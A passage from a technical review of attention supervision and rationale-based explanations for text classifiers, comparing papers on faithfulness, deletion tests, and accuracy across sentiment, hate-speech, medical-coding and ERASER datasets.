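In the first section's example, "The film was surprisingly dull", the attention weights were 0.03, 0.08, 0.03, 0.23 and 0.62. If "dull" is the most influential word, probes-needed is 1 and mass-needed is 0. If "film" is the most influential word, a reader who follows the attention weights checks "dull" and "surprisingly" first, so probes-needed is 3 and mass-needed is 0.62 + 0.23 = 0.85. Lower scores are better, and a random ranking has an average mass-needed of 0.5.

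On GFBF, supervision improved both scores dramatically. The last two columns cover correct predictions only:

| Attention on GFBF | Probes to reach a marked word | Probes to reach the most influential word | Mass-needed for the most influential word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 8.00 | 8.46 | 0.78 |
| 100 rationales | 1.73 | 2.06 | 0.12 |
| All rationales | 1.55 | 2.02 | 0.10 |

For wrong predictions, the number of probes needed to find the most influential word fell from 8.71 to 2.68 with supervision. Unsupervised attention did worse than a random ranking. In the sentence "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", attention concentrated on the target, "Medicare", before supervision and on "hurt" afterward.

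This improvement may have come from the classifier relying more on the words its attention was trained to emphasise, or from the attention moving to words the classifier already used. Zhong and colleagues compared each model's attention with that model's own most influential word, so their scores don't separate the two. The second probably accounts for much of the change, because the unsupervised classifier was already right 80% of the time, which would be difficult without using verbs such as "hurt". If so, supervision made attention a more accurate explanation of the classifier's decisions without restricting which words it could use.

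The results on MPQA were very different. In about 700 comparisons, crowd workers preferred the supervised attention 34.7% of the time and the unsupervised attention 18.0% of the time. The rest were draws. But a reader who followed the supervised attention would need 16.98 probes to reach the most influential word, and mass-needed was 0.688, worse than a random ranking. Zhong and colleagues give no matching figures for unsupervised attention on MPQA, so it is unclear whether supervision helped or hurt.

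Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the rationales is the cause. Rationales average fewer than two words in GFBF and more than four in MPQA, where they often include words the classifier doesn't need. For example, annotators marked "dissatisfaction over" in a sentence about China's dissatisfaction over Taiwan, so half of the target attention goes to "over". Zhong and colleagues recommend marking the fewest words that determine the sentiment.

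Superfluous words could explain a few extra probes, but hardly 17. If the attention were concentrated on a rationale of four or five words that included the most influential one, a reader would find that word within four or five probes. So either the attention often missed the rationale in new sentences, or the classifier often relied most on a word outside it. Such a word can affect the label despite its low weight, most obviously by changing the contextual vectors of its neighbours, as "not" does in "not good".

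### Guiding one layer or the whole network

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2025) reports the most thorough test of whether this kind of training makes classifiers rely on the marked words. Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird, a transformer similar to BERT that accepts long texts, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For the rationales, they used a rule that converts existing sentiment labels for phrases into marks on words. They ran each experiment with 15 random seeds.

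Their training adds an explanation loss to the classification loss. It is the mean absolute error between the rationale and the word scores from an attribution method, and they tried three methods:

- Top-layer attention takes the start token's weights in the last layer, averaged over the heads.
- Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers to estimate how much of each input word reaches the start token.
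- Input-times-gradient multiplies each word's input vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector, as an estimate of the word's contribution.

The first method covers one layer, while the other two cover the whole network. To see why this matters, suppose the annotator marked only "dull", and a two-layer network has learned to match this perfectly, so that the start token in the top layer attends only to the position of "dull". In the layer below, that position attends only to "film". Each position also keeps its own vector through a connection that bypasses attention, and rollout counts this vector as half of the result. After the first layer, the vector at "dull" is therefore half "film" and half "dull". After the second, the start token's vector is half its own earlier vector, a quarter "film" and a quarter "dull".

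Top-layer attention gives "film" a weight of zero, while rollout gives it the same weight as "dull". A loss on top-layer attention is already at its minimum here, so it does not train the lower layer to stop copying "film". Training can still reduce a loss on rollout by changing the lower layer's attention as well.

To judge the results, Ferreira and colleagues added two attribution methods they had not used in training. ALTI tracks how attention mixes words from layer to layer, using both the vectors being mixed and their weights. DecompX also covers the parts of the network that process each position separately, and it divides every vector into shares from each input word. One version of DecompX continues through the classifier head, the final part of the network, which outputs the label. On the unguided classifier, ALTI and the two versions of DecompX did best in tests that delete words.

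The table shows how well each method's scores agree with the rationales on held-out sentences. Each figure is the percentage of word pairs, one word marked in the rationale and one unmarked, in which the marked word scores higher, so 50 is chance. "Joint" training adds the two losses, and "bounded" training forces the explanation loss close to its minimum.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX with classifier head | DecompX |
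|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Input-times-gradient, joint | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Attention, bounded | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Rollout, bounded | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
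| Input-times-gradient, bounded | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

Joint training on top-layer attention, the usual form of attention supervision, raised the attention weights' agreement with the rationales from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement stayed about the same when word influence was measured with DecompX including the classifier head (58.5 before, 58.4 after), rollout, or input-times-gradient. By these three measures, the classifier relied on the marked words no more than before.

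ALTI is a partial exception, rising from 59.0 to 64.5. But ALTI's scores are computed partly from top-layer attention, so some of this rise may just reflect the weights that the training changed. Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement layer by layer and found that attention guidance had affected only the top layer. They call this "hacking" the explanation loss, because the network satisfies the loss in the top layer, the only one it covers, and continues to use unmarked words in the layers below.

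Joint training on rollout or input-times-gradient changed almost nothing, including the scores it was supposed to improve. Training on the explanation loss alone brought rollout's agreement with the rationales to 89.4, so the network can match them. Joint training fell short because matching the rationales conflicted with classification. With both losses, the explanation loss for rollout stopped at 0.064, twice the 0.032 it reached alone. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen its weight, λ, by the classification loss, which favours settings that leave the explanation loss high. As they raised λ as far as 100, the explanation loss fell towards its minimum, but the classification loss rose, more with rollout than with top-layer attention.

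### Forcing the explanation loss down

For the bounded version, Ferreira and colleagues stopped treating the explanation loss as one part of a sum. They minimized the classification loss on the condition that

explanation loss ≤ b

where b is close to the lowest value that training on the explanation loss alone could reach. An automatically adjusted penalty enforces the limit during training.

With this bound on rollout, agreement under DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3, or from 58.5 to 76.9 with the classifier head. Agreement also rose by a large amount under every other method, and the increase appeared throughout the layers. Guidance that covers the whole network with a strict enough bound can therefore make a classifier rely more on marked words.

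The same bound on top-layer attention raised the attention weights' agreement to 87.6, close to the maximum of 89.0, but DecompX's agreement fell to 56.8. This rules out the defence that attention supervision failed only because the joint version was too weak. Even with near-perfect attention weights, the rest of the network could still use other words.

The classifiers that relied more on marked words were worse at their task. The table shows macro F1 on sentences like those in training and on four other collections of reviews:

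| Training | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 94.36 | 91.01 | 94.41 | 91.20 | 83.89 |
| Attention, joint | 94.33 | 93.10 | 95.09 | 91.87 | 84.10 |
| Rollout, joint | 94.09 | 92.72 | 94.77 | 91.88 | 84.15 |
| Input-times-gradient, joint | 94.13 | 91.11 | 94.72 | 91.30 | 84.29 |
| Attention, bounded | 94.45 | 90.59 | 94.52 | 90.65 | 83.38 |
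| Rollout, bounded | 91.11 | 89.56 | 92.40 | 89.19 | 81.44 |
| Input-times-gradient, bounded | 91.59 | 75.80 | 88.99 | 83.35 | 79.95 |

The bound on rollout lowered performance by 3.25 points on the familiar kind of text and by between 1.4 and 2.5 points on other kinds. The bound on input-times-gradient lowered it more, and training was unstable. Only about one run in three reduced both losses, so Ferreira and colleagues had to train extra models to obtain 15 that did.

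Joint attention guidance slightly improved results on all four unfamiliar collections, with the largest gain on full film reviews. DecompX measurements showed no increase in reliance on the marked words, although such gains are usually attributed to one. Much of the gain came from avoiding bad runs, as the standard deviation on full film reviews fell from 4.38 to 2.44. Across individual runs, agreement with the rationales did not predict which classifiers would do well on unfamiliar text.

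To check agreement on unfamiliar text, Ferreira and colleagues drafted rationales for 50 Yelp reviews with a language model and corrected them by hand. On these reviews, joint attention guidance raised the attention weights' agreement with the rationales from 51.9 to 69.7, but the score for DecompX with the classifier head barely changed, from 59.5 to 59.1. The bound on rollout raised that score from 59.5 to 65.5, and raised the score for DecompX without the head from 60.3 to 67.9. So whole-network guidance also raised agreement on a new kind of review, but by much less than the 24 points it gained on the original sentences.

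Full film reviews were too long for ALTI and DecompX. On these reviews, joint guidance raised the attention weights' agreement from 70.0 to 74.6, and the bound on rollout raised rollout's agreement from 49.6 to 62.8.

Even where rollout guidance worked best, it did not exclude unmarked words. An agreement of 81.3 means that in almost one pair out of five, DecompX scored the unmarked word higher than the marked one. Agreement also depends only on the order of the scores, so unmarked words could rank below the marked ones and still have considerable combined influence.

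### Other classifiers and imperfect measures

Ferreira and colleagues tested one pretrained model on one task, sentiment analysis. They think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, but they didn't try any. Rationales also cover an unusually large share of their training text. Kamp and colleagues, who use the same rule to create rationales, report that they include 46% of the tokens in these sentences, compared with 19% in HateXplain.

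The attribution methods are approximations too. Jain and Wallace warned against treating gradients or leave-one-out as the truth about a model, and Kamp and colleagues point out that such methods tend to disagree even about the same text. In the first row of the agreement table, agreement with the rationales ranges from 27.9 to 59.0 for the same unguided classifiers, depending on the method, so no single figure in that row shows how much the classifiers rely on marked words.

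Changes within a column are better evidence because only the training differs. The bounded rollout result also shows that DecompX can detect a change in what the classifier uses, so its flat score under attention guidance is unlikely to mean that it is insensitive to such changes.

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, found a similar pattern with BERT and another attribution method, SHAP. SHAP estimates a word's contribution by adding and removing words in many combinations. They used the same film-review sentences and supervised the last layer's attention with KL divergence. On the scale used above, agreement with the rationales rose from 49 to 83 for the attention weights and fell from 64 to 61 for SHAP. On full film reviews with Zaidan and colleagues' marks, it rose from 64 to 70 for attention and fell from 61 to 60 for SHAP.

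They also ran a test that doesn't depend on an attribution method. They took 500 film reviews for training and altered the punctuation in a quarter of them, so that sentences ended in exclamation marks if the review was positive and question marks if it was negative. They then tested the classifiers on reviews with the punctuation reversed, which a classifier that relies on the punctuation gets wrong.

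BERT without attention supervision had a macro F1 of only 0.07 on the reversed reviews. Supervision with squared error raised this to 0.27 when the target was the human rationales, but only to 0.09 when it was randomly chosen words. Supervised attention can therefore reduce a classifier's reliance on unmarked tokens, but Herrewijnen and colleagues note that SHAP did not reveal this change. Attribution scores can stay flat despite a real effect, which somewhat weakens the case against attention supervision.

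Supervision was still far from preventing the classifier from using punctuation. The supervised classifier scored 0.27 and still followed the punctuation in most of the reversed reviews. When half of the training reviews had altered punctuation, the unsupervised classifier scored 0.00 and the supervised one 0.07.

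## Tests that delete or isolate the explanation

Deletion tests don't need an attribution method to estimate what a classifier used. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted label's probability falls when the explanation's words are deleted, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept. If attention supervision makes a classifier depend more on the marked words, deleting them should lower its confidence more than before.

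### What each design leaves to test

A classifier with supervised attention takes the whole text as input, so it could score well or badly on either the deletion or the isolation test. Suppose it labels "The film was surprisingly dull" negative and its attention highlights "surprisingly dull". Only a test can show whether it would be just as confident with those words deleted, leaving "The film was".

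The design of a select-then-predict model fixes one of the two results, sufficiency, at exactly zero, because the predictor never receives the unselected words. If the selector keeps "surprisingly dull" and the predictor gives the negative label a probability of 0.92, the probability stays at 0.92 when the tester deletes everything else. Sufficiency would also be zero if the selector had kept only "The" as a code for the label, so a perfect score is no evidence of a good selection. The score can differ from zero only if the tester sends the shortened text back through the selector, which might then drop "surprisingly" too.

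Comprehensiveness also depends on whether the mask stays fixed or the selector runs again. If the mask stays fixed, deleting "surprisingly dull" leaves the predictor with no text, and the result shows only its default guess. If the selector runs again on "The film was", it might pick "film", and the model might still predict negative. It is more informative to measure how much evidence the selector left behind, as Yu and colleagues did for beer reviews with a second predictor.

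*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* calls select-then-predict models "inherently faithful" and evaluates them only by how well they predict labels from the selected text. A model can score well on this measure because its selections contain enough evidence, but selection leakage would also raise its score.

### Supervised attention on hate speech

Mathew and colleagues ran both deletion tests on HateXplain, using the five tokens with the highest attention because annotators marked about that many. They also chose tokens with LIME, an attribution method that deletes words at random many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. The table lists their BERT results beside those from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, in which Eilertsen and colleagues supervised a single attention head.

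| Classifier | Source of explanation | IOU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no supervision | Attention | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, no supervision | LIME | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, last layer supervised | Attention | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, last layer supervised | LIME | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| BERT, one head supervised | Attention | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

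In Mathew and colleagues' results, supervision made BERT's attention worse on all four measures, including agreement with annotators. Training evidently failed to bring attention closer to the human rationales, so these scores show little about what successful supervision does. The comparison with LIME is more informative. Before supervision, deleting the most-attended words lowered confidence by 0.447, about as much as deleting the words LIME chose (0.436). Afterwards, the drops were 0.424 for the most-attended words and 0.500 for LIME's. The supervised classifier therefore depended heavily on some words that its attention did not highlight.

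Supervision did move the attention of their recurrent network towards the annotators' words, raising token F1 from 0.369 to 0.506. But deleting the highlighted words hurt the network about as much as before (comprehensiveness went from 0.278 to 0.281), and sufficiency got slightly worse, from 0.001 to 0.039. This is the fairest comparison in either paper, because the same researchers ran the same test with and without supervision, and the attention did change.

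With one supervised head, IOU F1 is about four times as high as for plain BERT attention. Comprehensiveness is 0.030 lower, and sufficiency improves by 0.070 to roughly zero. The highlighted words alone are therefore enough to keep the prediction, but the classifier doesn't depend on them any more than plain BERT depended on its own most-attended words. When Mathew and colleagues gave the attention loss more weight, plausibility and sufficiency also improved and comprehensiveness got worse.

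The dataset makes this pattern easy to produce. Three words that annotators often marked appear in 30% of the hateful posts, and three others appear in 47% of the offensive ones. Most of these six words are slurs or insults. If attention moves to such a word, the word alone may keep the classifier confident, even if supervision hasn't changed how the classifier works. When the word is removed, the rest of the post can still be hostile enough to support the same label.

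Eilertsen and colleagues describe their explanations as "more faithful and human-aligned". Their results clearly support the claim that the explanations are more human-aligned. The claim that they are more faithful depends on sufficiency, because the three other BERT models whose attention they list all have higher comprehensiveness, at 0.424 to 0.479. They interpret the comprehensiveness score as a sign that the model uses the wider context as well as the highlighted words.

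Even the small differences between the two papers are uncertain. The figures for plain BERT match those that Mathew and colleagues published. Eilertsen and colleagues trained their own version without supervision, but they report no deletion scores for it. Its IOU F1 was 0.019, compared with the published 0.130, so the two baselines differ in some way. Eilertsen and colleagues also don't state how many tokens they deleted. Their precision of 0.937 and recall of 0.579 would imply highlights of three or four tokens, if rationales average about five and a half. Deleting three or four tokens should lower the classifier's confidence less than deleting five, which could account for the whole fall in comprehensiveness.

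Each classifier loses the words that its own attention ranks highest, so the scores above depend both on which words are deleted and on how much the classifier relies on them. A simpler way to find out whether supervision changed the classifier is to delete the annotators' words from the same posts for both versions, but neither paper reports this test.

The gap is much wider on HateBRXplain, the Portuguese dataset. Supervised attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.454 and a sufficiency of −0.036. For the same pretrained model without supervision, comprehensiveness was about twice as high, at 0.909 for words chosen by LIME and 0.846 for words chosen by SHAP, although Eilertsen and colleagues warn that such methods may not reflect the model's actual decision process. The LIME and SHAP figures come from another paper's classifiers, so differences in training or in the number of deleted words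 may explain part of the gap.

### Changing the training target

Muscato and colleagues retrained the one-head method on other versions of the human rationale. Besides the majority vote and the union, they used random tokens and graded targets, which preserve how many annotators marked each token. With the graded targets, they also used graded labels for training.

| Target | English IOU F1 | English comp. | English suff. | Portuguese IOU F1 | Portuguese comp. | Portuguese suff. |
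|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 | 0.716 | 0.454 | −0.036 |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.428 | −0.031 | 0.321 | 0.259 | 0.080 |
| Random | 0.557 | 0.380 | −0.010 | 0.373 | 0.268 | 0.073 |
| Graded, KL divergence | 0.530 | 0.406 | −0.033 | 0.429 | 0.388 | 0.040 |
| Graded, cross-entropy | 0.372 | 0.332 | 0.012 | 0.105 | 0.142 | 0.289 |

The random target has the highest IOU F1 in English. This result isn't enough to conclude that human rationales contribute nothing to attention supervision, because Muscato and colleagues describe the random rationales only as "tokens randomly sampled". They don't say whether they sampled from the whole post or only from the words annotators had marked, or which rationale they used as the reference when scoring the results.

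The scores suggest that the random tokens were drawn from the words annotators had marked. Two independent random choices of five tokens from a 23-token post have an expected token F1 of about 0.22, but the model trained on random tokens scored 0.635. No classifier could predict a random draw from all the words in a new post that well, and it would be strange if training on arbitrary words taught it which ones annotators prefer. In Portuguese, the random and union targets also give very similar results. If the random tokens did come from the marked words, this target is a subset of the human rationale and not a control. Herrewijnen and colleagues did use randomly chosen words as a control in their punctuation test, where human rationales helped much more.

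The deletion scores are also hard to rank. The majority row repeats Eilertsen and colleagues' explanation scores, which are averages over five runs, while Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed. In English, the standard deviation of comprehensiveness across the original runs was 0.019, so the gap between majority and union is too small to be meaningful. In Portuguese, the majority target's lead over the union is larger than the standard deviation of 0.114, but the comparison is still between an average and a single run.

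Across the configurations Muscato and colleagues tested, comprehensiveness and sufficiency had a correlation of −0.52 in English and −0.74 in Portuguese. Lower sufficiency scores are better, so the negative correlation means that explanations that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, which is not the trade-off the paper describes. The explanations that did well on both could be better, or they could just be longer, since highlighting more words usually improves both scores.

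Five people also rated 40 explanations for faithfulness, partly by judging whether the prediction would change without the highlighted words. For one post, four of the five gave the top score. The raters saw the text, the highlights and the predicted label but could not run the classifier, so they were guessing the result of a deletion test.

### Medical records

Attention can also be nearly sufficient without supervision from human rationales. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested three classifiers that assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. The classifiers compute separate attention weights for each code and were trained only on the codes. The researchers measured the drop in precision among the top five or eight predicted codes, rather than the change in a probability.

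PLM-ICD, a transformer pretrained on medical text, gave the strongest result. Given only its 200 most-attended tokens, 11% to 16% of the input, it lost about 10% of its precision on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. Deleting highly attended tokens reduced its performance less than that of LAAT, a recurrent network with the same kind of attention layer. On the older of the two code systems, deletion even reduced PLM-ICD's performance less than that of the simplest of the three classifiers, a convolutional network. Li and colleagues think pretraining helps PLM-ICD extract relevant information from the remaining text.

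Discharge summaries often repeat the evidence for a code. Medically trained annotators marked 150 of them and found an average of 36 supporting passages for about 15 codes. A summary might mention a patient's diabetes in the history, the list of diagnoses and the medication. An explanation that highlights only the first mention can be sufficient, but deleting that mention will barely change the classifier's prediction. So the better a classifier is at using repeated evidence, the lower the explanation's comprehensiveness may be, even if the explanation correctly shows some of what the classifier used.

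PLM-ICD's 200 tokens also matched the annotators' words poorly, with a token F1 of 8.8% when position is ignored. Recall was 56%, and much of the low score comes from the cut-off, since a typical passage has about five tokens and most of the 200 were bound to be wrong. The tokens were still nearly enough for the common codes, which again shows that an explanation can be sufficient without being plausible.

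Li and colleagues then trained PLM-ICD's attention on rationales from a large language model, Gemini 2-Flash. Agreement with the annotators rose by about one F1 point, and coding accuracy barely changed. Their deletion results are for the classifiers trained on codes alone, so they don't show whether this supervision made the classifier rely more on the highlighted words.

### Comparing with random words

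In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras compared explanations with randomly chosen words, which gives a baseline for judging whether a comprehensiveness score is good. They trained BERT on six sets of reviews and tested each classifier on reviews of the same kind and of two other kinds. For each text, they deleted or kept the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results.

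They rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1, with higher being better. The table gives comprehensiveness on the kind of text each classifier was trained on. The last column uses attention weights multiplied by their gradients, so a weight counts for more if changing it would change the output.

| Reviews | Random words | Attention | Attention times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
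| IMDB | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Yelp | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Digital music | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pantry products | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Musical instruments | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

Attention does slightly better than random words on the film sentences but no better on the instrument reviews, even though its raw score is better on the instrument reviews (0.26) than on the film sentences (0.22). Attention times gradient does better than random words on all six datasets.

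The scores can also mislead when the type of text changes. Chrysostomou and Aletras expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar reviews, but many scores rose. For a classifier trained on Yelp, the comprehensiveness of DeepLift, another attribution method, was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on film-review sentences and 0.23 on IMDB. Random words scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's lead was 0.04 each time. The scores rose because the classifier was more sensitive to losing any words from the unfamiliar text. When a classifier trained on instrument reviews was tested on reviews of pantry products, attention scored 0.22, lower than the 0.27 for random words.

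Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method on unfamiliar text only if it beats randomly chosen words, and trusting it more the larger its lead. The same comparison would help interpret the HateXplain results. A supervised model's comprehensiveness of 0.417 may be mostly due to the highlighted words, or deleting any few words from a short post may lower the predicted probability nearly as much. The two HateXplain papers report no scores for random deletion.

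### Text unlike the training data

The main objection to deletion tests, raised in the first section, is that fragments such as "The film was" are unlike the training data, so a fall in confidence may come from the broken sentence rather than from lost evidence. Deletion tests can also miss evidence that the classifier used. A classifier that labels every strange fragment negative will stay confident about negative reviews whichever words the tester deletes.

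Part of the answer is to measure what the classifier does with no text at all. Chrysostomou and Aletras follow an earlier proposal by Carton and colleagues and replace the whole input with zeros. Ignoring negative values, their rescaled comprehensiveness is

fall without the explanation ÷ fall with a blank input

and their rescaled sufficiency is one minus the same ratio for the explanation on its own. Suppose the full sentence has a probability of 0.92 of being negative and "surprisingly dull" has 0.89, for a raw sufficiency of 0.03. If a blank input has 0.50, the rescaled score is 1 − 0.03 ÷ 0.42 = 0.93. If a blank input has 0.88, it is only 1 − 0.03 ÷ 0.04 = 0.25, because the classifier would have predicted negative anyway. This corrects for a strong default guess, but a blank input is no more natural than a fragment.

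In retraining after removal, the tester deletes the explanation from every training text, trains a new classifier on the rest and checks how far accuracy falls. The new classifier is familiar with shortened texts, but it may learn to use words that the original ignored. If the original relied on "dull" and the new one learns to rely on "film", accuracy holds up and "dull" looks unimportant. Retraining therefore measures whether the remaining words contain enough information, not which words the original classifier used. Chrysostomou and Aletras left it out because they wanted to test fixed classifiers on new kinds of text.

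Chrysostomou and Aletras's results for FRESH nevertheless come close to a retraining test of sufficiency, since FRESH trains a new classifier on the tokens that an attribution method ranks highest. If ordinary sufficiency measured how informative those tokens are, it should rank the attribution methods in the same order as FRESH's accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.97 on film-review sentences, but −0.11 on digital music and 0.16 on pantry products. These correlations are imprecise because they compare only five methods, but Chrysostomou and Aletras found no consistent relationship across datasets and conclude that deletion scores can't predict how well FRESH will do.

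Select-then-predict models largely avoid the problem when they label ordinary texts, because their predictors were trained on shortened ones. HardKuma kept just 1.9% of the words in IMDB reviews and had an F1 of 82.0, compared with 87.4 for a similar full-text network. On unfamiliar reviews, its F1 was not significantly different from the full-text network's in nine of twelve tests, though with five runs each, such tests can miss real differences. With its better attribution methods, FRESH showed no significant difference in five of twelve tests. It could also fail badly: a version trained on Yelp using attention times gradient scored 59.3 on film-review sentences, compared with 86.8 for a full-text classifier.

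For these models, retraining is also the right way to study the words the selector left out. The only open question is whether those words contained evidence, and training a new classifier on them can test this.

Training with random masking gets the classifier used to missing words before testing. Jethani and colleagues trained their evaluator this way, and Jacovi and Goldberg's predict-select-verify trains its predictor on partial texts for the same reason. One classifier can then handle both full texts and fragments, but the training can change which words it relies on, so the test may not apply to a classifier trained in the ordinary way. The masks also have to resemble the explanations. If each word in a 23-word post has an even chance of staying, only about one training text in 190 will have five words or fewer. Varying the share of words kept would solve this.

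Graded perturbation shrinks tokens' vectors instead of deleting tokens. In the version that Muscato and colleagues describe, the comprehensiveness test removes a share of each vector in proportion to the token's score in the explanation, and the sufficiency test keeps a share in proportion to that score. With the attention weights from the first section's example, the comprehensiveness test would leave "dull" with 38% of its vector, "surprisingly" with 77% and the other words with almost all of theirs. The sufficiency test would leave "dull" with 62%, "surprisingly" with 23% and "film" with 8%.

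This avoids choosing a cut-off and keeps the sentence whole, but a classifier is trained on neither shrunken vectors nor broken sentences. Attention weights also sum to one, so unless the tester rescales them, the sufficiency test weakens even the highlighted words. If attention is split evenly between "surprisingly" and "dull", the test halves each word's vector. This may be why the majority-trained model's sufficiency on English posts worsened from −0.013 with deletion to 0.283 with graded perturbation.

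The two kinds of test can also rank explanations in opposite orders. Among the five Portuguese models in the table, the one trained on graded targets with cross-entropy had the lowest comprehensiveness when Muscato and colleagues deleted words (0.142) and the highest when they shrank vectors (0.554). Across about ten configurations, the two versions of comprehensiveness had a correlation of 0.41 in English and 0.01 in Portuguese.

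## Accuracy, agreement with humans and transfer to new domains

Marking rationales is expensive, so developers usually hope that the marks will improve a classifier's labels as well as its explanations. A direct test of whether attention supervision or mask supervision does this better would use the same texts, marks and encoder for both. None of the papers discussed here reports exactly that experiment, but several come close.

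### The nearest comparisons

In *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) compared a supervised attention model with a sentence-selecting pipeline. Doctors wrote prompts that each name a treatment, an alternative and an outcome. The classifier decides whether the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. Doctors also marked the passage that gives the answer. The reports average 4,200 words and only a few snippets matter for any one prompt, so the main difficulty is finding the evidence.

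The pipeline's predictor receives only the selected sentences, while the attention model receives the whole report. The attention model is first trained to attend to the marked passages, then trained on the labels without an attention loss. Both models use small recurrent networks.

| Network | Macro F1 | Share of attention on marked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone, no report | 0.472 | – |
| Sentence pipeline | 0.417 | – |
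| Attention, labels only | 0.505 | 5.9% |
| Attention, trained first on the marks | 0.520 | 12.5% |
| Marked passage supplied at test time | 0.739 | – |

The attention model scored ten points higher than the pipeline. The pipeline did worse because its selector missed the correct passage so often that the predictor would have done better with no report at all. Hiding the rest of the text was not the cause, since a network that reads only the correct passage scores 0.739, far above any network that reads the whole report.

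The marks added little to the attention model. On validation data, its five runs scored between 0.488 and 0.513 with the marks and between 0.477 and 0.513 without them, so the gain of 0.015 in the table could be chance. Lehman and colleagues also tracked how well the attention separated marked from unmarked tokens. The separation peaked during training on the marks and fell steeply once training on the labels began. Freezing the attention at that peak made the predictions worse.

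The two methods aren't directly comparable, because the attention loss stops before label training starts, and the attention model weights single tokens while the pipeline selects whole sentences. The encoder also matters more than either method. When DeYoung and colleagues ran the pipeline on their version of this dataset, it scored 0.471 with a recurrent encoder and 0.708 with a BERT model pretrained on scientific text, but nobody tested the attention model with that BERT encoder.

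The ERASER benchmark includes attention models and mask models for all seven datasets, but the paper describes no training loss on attention, so it can't show what attention supervision adds. It does give an idea of how much a mask lowers label scores, because the attention model is essentially the joint model's predictor without a selector, and on four datasets both use BERT. The label scores below are accuracy for the commonsense questions and macro F1 for the rest.

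| Dataset | Full text, attention | Mask, labels only | Mask, with marks | Token F1, labels only | Token F1, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.970 | 0.920 | 0.914 | 0.322 | 0.285 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.000 | 0.456 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.487 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.000 | 0.331 |
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.379 | 0.692 |

When trained with the marks, the mask model scores between 0 and 5.6 points below the full-text model. The marks greatly improve agreement with annotators on three of the four datasets, but they change the label score by at most 1.4 points. On MultiRC, token F1 rises from zero to 0.456, while label F1 rises by 0.007. DeYoung and colleagues also noticed that the agreement and label scores were barely related.

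The BERT pipeline did worse than the joint model on all four datasets, with the largest gap on e-SNLI (0.733 compared with 0.917). The pipeline selects single tokens on e-SNLI, so the gap there can't be due to selecting whole sentences, which is the explanation DeYoung and colleagues suggest for the pipeline's lower scores. A more likely cause is that its predictor trains on the annotators' own marks, whose pattern reveals the label, and the selector reproduces that pattern imperfectly at test time. On FEVER, where the evidence consists of whole sentences, the BERT pipeline scored 0.877 and the full-text model 0.870, so selecting text did not lower the score.

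In Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), *Evaluating Explanations*, attention supervision competes with multitask learning, which adds a second output to the classifier and trains it to tag the words that annotators marked. Both methods use the same BERT model and Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
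|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Marks through a tagging output | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Marks through attention | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

This comparison is well controlled, but neither classifier has a mask. The tagging output resembles a selector only in its training loss and does not remove any words.

The attention result depended on the quality of the marks. When Pruthi and colleagues removed marks at random, accuracy fell as the share of missing marks rose (a correlation of −0.72). They also tested deliberately empty explanations while training BERT to imitate another classifier's labels. These explanations marked the first tenth of the tokens if the label was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. A selector and predictor could use this code to label every review correctly. But using it for attention supervision with 1,000 reviews lowered accuracy from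 91.5% to 82.8%, probably because it drew attention to the opening words regardless of their meaning.

*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) turns the deletion tests into training losses. An extractor scores every token while a classifier reads the full text. If the extractor picks "surprisingly dull" from the example sentence, training pushes the classifier to lose confidence when it sees only "The film was" and to stay confident when it sees only "surprisingly dull". Another loss pulls the extractor's scores towards the human rationale. This training encourages the classifier to depend on the highlighted words, but the classifier can still see the rest of the text.

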